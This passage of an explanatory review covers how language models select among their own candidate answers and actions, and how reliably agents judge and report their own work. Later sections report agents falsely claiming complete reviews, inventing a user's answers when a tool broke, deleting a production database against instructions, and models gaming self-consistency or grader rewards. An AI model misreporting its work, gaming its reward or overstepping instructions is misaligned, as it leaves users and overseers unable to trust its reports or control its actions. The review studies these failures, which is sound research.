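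In one example, the problem was to count the ways of arranging the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. One solution gave 8. The other used almost the same reasoning but also multiplied by the seven positions the number 7 could take, which gave the correct answer of 56. That step was the main difference between the two solutions, and four of the five side-by-side comparisons favoured the correct one.

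Most of Guan and Du's experiments used one model to write solutions and another to judge them. In a separate experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini each judged its own solutions. The table compares the tournament with a majority vote and with a method in which the model approves or rejects each solution on the same five aspects. The first two tests are mathematics competitions. Humanity's Last Exam contains hard academic questions, and the chess test requires a legal final move.

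| Model and test | Majority vote | Yes-or-no approval | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, AIME | 88.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, HMMT | 37.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, legal chess moves | 62.7% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, AIME | 53.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, HMMT | 25.8% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
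| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, legal chess moves | 43.7% | 49.0% | 53.3% |

The tournament also came first for both models on a fifth test, which asked for the strongest chess move. Some of its leads are tiny: Gemini-2.5-Flash solved one more HMMT problem with the tournament than with the majority vote, and GPT-5-mini's lead over yes-or-no approval on Humanity's Last Exam is two questions out of 300. Others are substantial, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash's 31 more legal chess moves out of 300. Guan and Du give neither coverage nor single-solution accuracy for the chess test, so it shows that self-ranking can beat a vote but not how much of the possible gain it achieved.

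Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse than the vote on both mathematics tests and on legal chess moves when it judged by yes-or-no approval, but better on all three when it used pairwise comparisons. Pairwise judging also worked best for TMAX-9B when it ranked its own actions. However, the pairwise tournament requires 70 judgements per question (seven matches × five aspects × two orders), compared with 40 for yes-or-no approval.

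A judge doesn't need to be very accurate to find a rare correct solution in a knockout tournament. In Guan and Du's main experiments, the judges' majority vote favored the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If one of eight solutions is correct and match results are independent, it will win all three of its matches with probability between 0.784³ ≈ 0.48 and 0.923³ ≈ 0.79, compared with 0.125 for a random pick. The tournament's real success rate may be lower, because questions with only one correct solution in eight are probably also harder to judge.

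### Recalling facts and recognising them

Facts differ from calculations because a model can't work out a date or name it never learned. Song and colleagues predicted that checking would add little, and tested this with 3,610 trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models' average accuracy was at most 41%, but filtering their answers improved it by less than one percentage point at every model size.

Newer evidence shows that models can recognise facts they can't reliably recall. In work with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues showed that recognition develops before recall. They also found that it lasts longer. When they continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to supply the earlier answers but could still often tell a right answer from a wrong one.

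GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were then tested on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognise the answers for well-known events, but could do neither for little-discussed ones. For events between these extremes, they recognised many answers that they could not recall.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in this middle range. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time when Davidson and colleagues supplied it, and rejected an incorrect score 88% of the time. If it judges one correct and one incorrect score independently, there are four possible results:

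| Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the correct score | 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% |
| Accepts only the incorrect score | 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 2% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 10% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 ≈ 18% |

A selector that picks the accepted score and guesses when the verdicts are the same would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

This doesn't directly contradict the trivia result, because Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N. They supplied the correct answer, along with a wrong answer that the model had not written. In self-ranking, the correct answer has to appear among the model's own samples, and the wrong answers are ones the model itself was likely to give. More reasoning left GPT 5.4's overall accuracy at checking about the same, but made the model more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

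*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can write as people did in the past, comes closer to self-ranking because the wrong answers were the model's own. The researchers asked each model to choose between the true answer and an answer it had written that had scored badly. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers. The researchers contrast this with *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which found that models acquired the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand.

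*Chronologic* is evidence against the idea that a model always prefers its own mistakes. In these cases, the model could recognise the right answer but hadn't written it. The true answer still came from outside the model, however, so the paper doesn't show that a model can find the best of several answers it wrote.

### Finding errors in research papers

The strongest evidence that models can judge complex work comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark called CRED from a detailed list of errors possible in government policy studies. They measured recall, the share of known errors that an automated checker finds.

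The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, eighteen months before the latest results. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about 90 times less than it had a year earlier.

These papers are long, and their errors can lie in the data, the statistics or the interpretation. A model that finds nearly all of them must follow complicated arguments closely. The results also show how quickly studies of judgement go out of date. Most of the models tested by Song and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues are older than the ones that missed two out of three errors.

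A finished paper includes its data, methods and results, so a checker can look for errors by comparing one part with another, such as a table with the text. This differs from ranking one's own untried actions, which requires predicting their effects.

The origin of the error also matters. People have identified and categorized each error in CRED, so the checker can look for errors of that kind, but there is no such list for an agent's mistakes. The checker also might not make the known errors in a paper itself, whereas a model judging its own actions may repeat the mistake that produced them.

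High recall also doesn't guarantee good selection, because recall doesn't count false alarms. A checker that reports an error in every paper has 100% recall but can't rank anything. Suppose 20% of an agent's actions are good, the model proposes eight at a time, and a judge flags 99% of the bad ones. The agent picks at random from the unflagged actions, or from all eight if the judge flags everything.

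| Good actions that the judge wrongly flags | Chosen action is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 80% | 38% |

Random choice would succeed 20% of the time and a perfect judge 83%. With the same recall, the judge recovers over 90% of the possible gain in one case and less than a third in the other. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested how many reported errors were real, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, for that test, so the result can't be combined with the 99%.

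The 99% applies only to papers with a single error, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. This matters for agents because all the candidate actions may have flaws, and the agent must then judge which flaw matters least. The checkers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, which is a problem for a selector that ranks actions by confidence scores.

### What self-ranking needs

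Self-ranking works only if at least one candidate is good and the model can tell how it differs from the bad ones. Guan and Du found that a lack of correct solutions limited their tournament's gains on Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues made the candidates easier to tell apart. They replaced wrong answers to trivia questions with answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong answers in mathematics by 100. The models then chose much better on trivia, and every model they tested also improved on mathematics.

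A model's own wrong answers are rarely so obvious. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain chart position in a certain week. The models rejected a wrong song more reliably when it was a random song from the top ten than when it had held that position a week earlier or later. Sampled candidates often resemble these near misses, because a model is more likely to generate plausible answers.

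Self-ranking gets harder when selection is repeated. When Song and colleagues used a knockout tournament, each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. The model has already ranked any wrong answer that survives the early rounds above another answer, so later rounds contain a larger share of the mistakes it fails to detect.

The same thing happens, more severely, when a model trains on its own verdicts. Song and colleagues trained models on the answers they had approved, and the gain from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also produced fewer different answers, which made them less likely to find a rare correct one in many attempts.

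In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled. But on the hardest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, so its answers agreed perfectly with each other.

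An agent that only ranks its samples, without training on the results, avoids this collapse. Its success depends largely on whether it can tell which action is better. Kimi K3 could check a script against the limit of 30 items per folder, but reading the script more carefully would not have revealed, for example, that another program was about to delete the folder.

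## Improving selection: trained judges, execution and combination

Training can make a selector less likely to overlook flaws that are visible in the text. If the selector lacks a fact, such as that another program will delete a folder, running something is the only way to find out. If all the candidates are bad, the agent needs to generate a new one.

### Training a small model to choose

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, to choose among the original's answers. Given a problem and 2 to 16 numbered solutions, the copy reasons about them and selects the best one. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward if that solution is correct. The researchers used problems that the original model solved less than half the time, and at least half of the solutions in every list were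 wrong, so picking at random would bring little reward.

The table shows results with eight candidates per problem. The selector for the three mathematics competitions was trained on mathematics, and the one for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was trained on code.

| Test | Single attempt | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Oracle | Fraction recovered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
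| AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 0.14 → 0.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 0.02 → 0.74 |
| HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 0.06 → 0.40 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | 34.7% | 36.8% | 45.6% | 0.10 → 0.28 |

Before training, the model chose barely better than chance. Afterwards, it chose among mathematics solutions about as well as the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is nearly five times its size, so the smaller model's size had not been the main obstacle.

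A simple majority vote did almost as well on AIME, scoring 63.3% and 52.6%. On HMMT, however, the vote was no better than a single attempt and scored 11 points below the trained selector. Each competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

The selector also worked on solutions from stronger models. Given eight HMMT solutions by Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 40.4% to 56.3%, while a perfect judge would have reached 56.7%. Qwen3-8B reached 55.8% by choosing among its own solutions without extra training.

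Training helped much less with code. On programs written by Qwen3-8B, the code selector recovered only about 7% of the possible gain. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the training labels were less reliable, because a buggy program can pass a short list of tests and a correct one can fail for an unrelated reason. Judging a program also requires considering unusual inputs and speed.

### Training one model to write and judge

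Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to do both jobs. In each round, the model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests show which are correct. It then compares pairs of these solutions and scores each one, which the software converts to a number v from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for judging a pair is

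reward = ½ × Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores within 0.2 of y.

A model that scores a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 earns a reward of 0.9, while a model that scores both 0.5 earns nothing. Without the 0.2 limit, the model learned to score every solution near 0.5, which always earned half the maximum reward.

If both solutions in a pair could be wrong, the model could also earn rewards by writing empty programs and recognising them as wrong. The researchers therefore used only pairs with at least one correct solution.

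With 16 candidates and 32 comparisons per problem, the jointly trained model solved 53.9% of one set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained in the same way to score each solution separately. Joint training also raised the success rate of single attempts by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, although the model wrote only half as many solutions during training.

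Singh and colleagues also designed a version of the Swiss-system tournament that needs no training. It gives every candidate a minimum number of comparisons, then pairs candidates with similar scores. With GPT-OSS-20B on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the tournament reached 76.3% with 48 comparisons among 16 candidates, compared with 72.5% for the same number of random pairings.

They then applied the tournament to 300 real software repair problems from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight repairs for each problem and judged them from the problem description and the proposed changes alone. Taking the first repair solved 26.3% of the problems, scoring each repair separately solved 28.3%, and comparing repairs in pairs solved 33.3%.

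Scoring candidates separately often failed because too many got full marks. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions a 10 and ended up with one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the solutions in pairs, it chose one with a faster algorithm.

### A critic that learns from complete runs

These training methods require labels showing which candidates are correct. Nobody has such labels for an agent's next command, but researchers can check whether the whole run succeeded.

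In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 successful and failed runs to train a critic, a separate model that estimates how likely the agent is to succeed after a given action. A failed run may contain many good actions, and marking every action in it as bad would mislabel them. The researchers therefore trained the critic to predict a mix of the final result and its own estimates from later steps, which worked better than using the final result alone.

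In tests on 50 software repair tasks, the critic could choose among four actions at every step, among five complete runs, or both.

| Method | Specially trained Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Critic chooses each action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Critic chooses a complete run | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The result for GPT-4o is notable because the critic's training data included no GPT-4o runs. The critic was also built on Llama 3.1 70B, which Zainullina and colleagues describe as relatively modest compared with GPT-4o.

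When the critic chose the actions, its estimates for runs that later failed went up, which suggests that it was picking actions it overrated. Using more than eight candidates per step brought no further gain. The researchers expect that retraining the critic on the failures it caused would help, but they didn't test this.

Sampling several actions at a step adds relatively little computation, because most of an agent's computation goes into reading its long history, which the candidates share. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reduces computation further by comparing actions only at some steps. A trained 4-billion-parameter model scores the agent's first proposal, and the software generates alternatives only when the score suggests they are worth the extra computation.

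### How LLM-as-a-Verifier scores candidates

Some selectors can improve without training. A model that writes "5" as its score may have given a probability of 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 4, and the written score hides this. In LLM-as-a-Verifier, Kwok and colleagues have a model read two attempts at a task, then average all the possible scores for each attempt, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(v) × v.

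If another attempt gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the most likely score for both attempts is 5, but the first averages 4.8 and the second 4.6.

In the database example that produced 88 ties in 100 evaluations, averaging on the same five-point scale ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times. A 20-point scale raised this to 77 but still ranked the wrong attempt higher in the other 23.

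The full method scores each pair on three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output is in the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It runs each evaluation eight times, so comparing one pair takes 24 evaluations. On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, going from one evaluation to 16 raised the share of correct rankings from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank as the number of evaluations grew, because the model tended to repeat the same errors on harder examples.

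LLM-as-a-Verifier recovered 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where it chose among software repairs by three different models. On SWE-bench Verified, the models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, the selected repairs solved 78.2%, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. Always using the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, would have solved 76.8%, so selection solved only about seven more of the 500 tasks than that model alone.

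The method can also choose single actions. Increasing the number of candidates per step from one to nine raised success from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which simulates customer service. On TauBench, three candidates were enough to reach 54.0%.

The method is harder to use with models whose companies withhold token probabilities. To get around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then read to supply the score probabilities. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. Part of the improvement may come from Gemini's own judgement, since it was given the attempts as well as the analysis.

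### Running a candidate instead of predicting its effect

If the software can run a candidate command in a copy of the environment, the selector can use the command's actual effect instead of predicting it. Foster and colleagues improved selection this way in pilot experiments.

Executing candidates is easy when they are finished programs, because the software can run them all on the same inputs. Each candidate for an agent's next action, however, needs a fresh copy of the environment. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if software can't reliably save and restore its state.

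Their own agents worked in such environments, each in a Docker container, which isolates its files and programs from the rest of the computer. Tools exist for saving a running container, but they may not preserve the memory that programs share or the channels they use to communicate. Restored programs may also lose their links to the programs that started them.

Repeating all the earlier commands in a new container is slow, especially if they include compiling software or running long tests. It also may not recreate the same situation, because some results depend on timing, random numbers or outside systems.

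Other actions affect things outside any copy of the environment. Software can back up a folder before an agent deletes it, but it can't take back an email or a payment. For such actions, the agent may still gather evidence safely, for instance by checking which programs are using a folder. Even a successful trial shows only an action's immediate effect, so the selector still has to judge whether the action will help later.

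### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Testing a program requires running it and comparing its behavior with what it should do. When the same model writes the program and the test, it can make the same mistake in both.

Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days in a booking from Monday to Friday, including both Monday and Friday. The model misses the requirement to include both days, so it writes a program that returns 4 and a test that expects 4. A correct program would return 5 and fail the test.

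Writing tests before code doesn't prevent the same error from appearing in both. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a model wrote tests for industrial control programs first and did not see them while writing the code. This stopped it from fitting one to the other, but it could still misread the specification in both. Tests based on finished code may also accept a bug in that code as the intended behaviour, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025).

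*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) checked test suites that four recent models wrote from a specification alone. It ran each suite on a correct human-written program and on incorrect programs for the same request.

| Author of the tests | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
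| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |

A test suite helps with ranking only if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones. GLM-5.2's suites meet this condition: the correct program passed them 42% of the time, and wrong ones at most 17%. Fable 5's suites seem not to meet it, because most of the wrong programs passed them.

However, the last column covers only projects where the model had itself written a wrong program. Fable 5 had only seven of these, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 29%, and they were probably harder than the rest. The figures show that passing such a test suite is weak evidence of correctness, but they don't prove that Fable 5's tests would favour wrong programs.

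A selector can count how many tests each candidate passes instead of requiring it to pass them all, so one faulty test needn't eliminate a good program. But the tests still have to separate the candidates. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests by Qwen3-235B and found that they tended to fall into two groups, those most programs passed and those most failed. A test that every candidate passes doesn't help rank them, and one that most fail may expose a common mistake or may itself be wrong.

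*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured two sources of loss in selection on four sets of programming tasks, using CodeT, a method that chooses programs by their results on model-written tests. CodeT scored 4.3 to 7.7 points below the best possible use of those results. That best possible score was itself 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage, because some correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on every test.

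Better tests can't help when none of the generated programs is correct. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks still had no correct program after 500 attempts.

### Writing a new answer from the candidates

A model can also use its candidates without ranking them. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) had models write three answers to a question, read all three and then write a new one. They compared this method, Generative Self-Aggregation, with asking the model to pick the best of three answers. Both methods take four calls to the model.

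| Model and test | One ordinary answer | Choosing | Writing a new answer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 29.3% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, graduate-level science | 32.1% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, graduate-level science | 41.1% | 38.4% | 42.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Python exercises | 73.2% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Python exercises | 57.6% | 57.2% | 57.4% | 61.8% |

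Writing a new answer did better than choosing one in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and equally well in the other. Most of the gains were two points or less, and the results stayed far below the oracle's. On questions with a definite answer, a majority vote often did about as well.

More candidates did not always help. On competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B did best with five and slightly worse with more, perhaps because the longer prompt was harder to process.

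### Turning criticism into new candidates

Tomihari and Ichikawa's system first ranks the candidates, then uses the criticisms to write better ones. Before seeing any candidates, it draws up conditions that a correct solution must meet. The model then judges whether each candidate satisfies or violates each condition, or whether the evidence leaves this unclear. The software multiplies the resulting scores, so one serious problem is enough to give a candidate a low overall score. For example, a candidate with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.16.

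If no candidate scores at least 0.5, or if at least three judgements are unclear, the model writes three more solutions: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up and a new approach. New programs must compile and pass the tests that come with the problem. The model then judges those that pass against the original winner, which remains a candidate in case the repairs made things worse.

Tomihari and Ichikawa compared their method with LLM-as-a-Verifier, using Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on eight sets of problems. In each case, the same model wrote and judged the solutions. Their method did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three.

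The new candidates solved some LiveCodeBench problems that selection could not have solved. Of the 1,055 problems, Gemma's five original programs were all wrong on 117, and the method solved 18 of these. For Qwen, it solved 7 of 215. But the method also failed on some problems where at least one original program was correct, 18 with Gemma and 8 with Qwen. Gemma's total of 938 solved problems therefore equaled the number for which it had originally written a correct program, though the two sets of problems differed.

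Judging programs took longer than writing them. For each LiveCodeBench problem, Gemma spent an average of 40 seconds writing five programs, and LLM-as-a-Verifier then took 156 seconds to choose one. The other method, criticising, repairing and choosing again, took 109 seconds. The software ran the two methods differently, so their times are only roughly comparable.

### Are models better at producing than at choosing?

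Li, Feng and colleagues argue that models are better at writing a new answer than at choosing among candidates, because training teaches them to write answers but rarely to judge them. The best evidence is that writing a new answer had its clearest advantage when exactly one of the three candidates was correct. Models could also have answered those questions by choosing the correct candidate, but they succeeded less often that way.

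Writing a new answer from conflicting candidates also requires judgement, since the model has to decide which reasoning to follow. Toshniwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model often copied one candidate, and when it did this it was effectively choosing. Writing also gives the model another chance to solve the problem, which may itself explain some of the gain.

Li, Feng and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B gave higher probabilities to the text of its new answers than to the text it produced when choosing, and took this as a sign of greater confidence. But the model wrote each new answer with three similar ones in its prompt, and text that repeats parts of the prompt is easier to predict, whether or not it is correct.

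The comparison also used listwise selection, which often works poorly for small models. With pairwise comparisons, the result can reverse. On LiveCodeBench, Singh and colleagues found that their tournament was more accurate than repeatedly combining answers and needed fewer calls. Each round of combining also lowered the chance that any remaining answer was correct, because the model sometimes replaced a rare correct answer with a wrong one.

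The results from criticism and repair don't settle the question either. Gemma's advantage over LLM-as-a-Verifier on LiveCodeBench came entirely from problems where all the original programs were wrong. Where some were right and some wrong, it solved four fewer problems than LLM-as-a-Verifier. This shows that new candidates can help when there is no correct program to select, but it is little evidence about whether the model writes better than it judges. The experiment also didn't test having the model write three more programs without reading any criticism, so the gain may not have come from the criticism itself.

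Choosing and combining answers can work together. Singh and colleagues had a model repeatedly combine 16 answers to problems from AIME 2025. After every two rounds, they used pairwise comparisons to keep the best eight. Accuracy reached 93.3%, and combining alone took longer to reach a similar level.

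## What an agent's evaluation of itself can be relied on for

An agent can use its evaluation of itself to choose its next step, to decide whether a task is done, and to tell a person what it did. Developers can also use it to train a later model. A misjudgement that is harmless in one of these uses can do harm in another, depending on who could still catch it and whether anyone can undo the result.

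### Choosing the next step

Ranking a poor action above a better one can waste later steps too, because every later candidate builds on the result of the chosen action. An agent that edits the wrong settings file may spend ten steps investigating why the edit had no effect, even if it ranks its candidates well in each of those steps.

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of choosing well at each of 20 steps, and a single uncorrected bad choice ruins the run. If it corrects none of its bad choices, it will succeed 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If it notices and reverses half of them, it will succeed 0.975²⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

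Agents may notice far fewer than half of their earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that added features to a program in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

Some mistakes can't be reversed even if the agent notices them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate counts such a run as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

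Self-ranking can raise the success rate and still do harm overall. Suppose it raises the chance of a useful action from 50% to 55%, and each useful action saves an hour. The average gain is 3 minutes per step. If it also raises the chance of deleting irreplaceable data from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each deletion loses 100 hours of work, the average loss is 6 minutes per step. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so evaluators need to measure severity as well as frequency.

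### Deciding that the task is done

Declaring a task finished is also an action, so an agent that stops too early has ranked stopping above a better action. It then takes no further steps that could reveal the error.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the environment in 1,730 failed customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and only 3% in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind need to be tested to establish the cause.

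An agent's own tests may not help much in predicting whether its work will pass hidden tests. *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. Hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's final tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had failed.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving instead.

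An agent could still be useful if it knew when to doubt its results. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested this as part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. After each run, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. The researchers then calculated two scores:

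calibration = 1 − average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate

discrimination = share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher confidence.

For calibration, they first grouped runs with similar confidence. Discrimination is the same measure as AUROC, so 0.5 means the ratings carry no information.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose it solves 70% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect, so a manager can predict that about 30 of the next 100 tasks will fail. But its discrimination is 0.5, because it gives every task the same confidence, and the manager can't tell which tasks to check.

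Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. HAL's public summary, *Key Findings*, therefore recommends measuring the two separately.

Flawed answer keys can distort these scores. Twenty-four of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks contained errors, and Rabanser and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. An agent that confidently solves such a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong.

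Like self-certainty, HAL's discrimination score compares runs across different tasks, so it may overstate how well an agent can choose between two attempts at the same task.

### Reporting success to a person

People who delegate work to an agent often see only its report. A false report gives them no reason to look for the error.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which compares agents' reports with their transcripts. Twelve models performed five reviews, such as auditing a billing service's security or vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs. Each model did each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

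The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's history. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each report with the list of unopened files. It classed 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews as misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that files had been left unopened. The table shows five of the models.

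| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

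The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough review, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. The judge also came from the same company as three of the models, but it had the list of unopened files, which left less room for bias.

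In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to delegate work to other agents. Requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would have received fewer misleading reports, about 183 instead of 276, but an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning. This can happen when the main agent passes on another agent's claim without checking it.

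Two studies of real work found very different rates of misreporting by coding agents. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with these agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions.

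The SWE-chat figures are compatible because they use different thresholds. Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim about the work, including a wrong number of files. Zhang counted only overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Claude Opus 5 judged every session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. Different models worked on different, non-random sets of sessions, so the data can't show which model misreports most.

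One agent's false report can mislead other agents that rely on it. In a severe case from Transluce, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product and record the user's decisions for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 answers came back empty. The agent invented an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. The user noticed because they had never seen the questions. Otherwise, the other agents would have built on the invented answers.

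Yang and colleagues also measured how much work it took to deal with false claims that users challenged and agents then admitted. The median was three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and the averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures leave out false claims that nobody noticed and the consequences of acting on a false report, such as when a user deletes the only backup after an agent wrongly reports that it has copied the data.

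### Supplying the training signal for a later model

When a model's own verdicts determine what it learns, a misranking can affect every later run. Suppose 20% of a model's actions are good, and its judge approves 80% of them. Another 5% contain one particular mistake that the judge always approves. The remaining 75% are bad in other ways, and the judge approves 40% of them. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of action in proportion to its share of the approved actions.

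| Training rounds | Good actions | The mistake the judge always approves | Other bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 4 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | Under 1% |

At first, training helps because the judge rejects most of the other bad actions. Later, the mistake becomes the most common action because the judge approves it more often than it approves good actions. Real training is more complicated, but Shafayat and colleagues' mathematics model also improved before it collapsed.

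A grader that relies on an agent's report can reward the report instead of the work. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model simulating an environment learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. This may have helped o3, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

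Developers who discover the problem can return to an earlier version of the model, but they can't undo what the flawed version has already done for its users.

### Unable to judge, or disposed to misreport?

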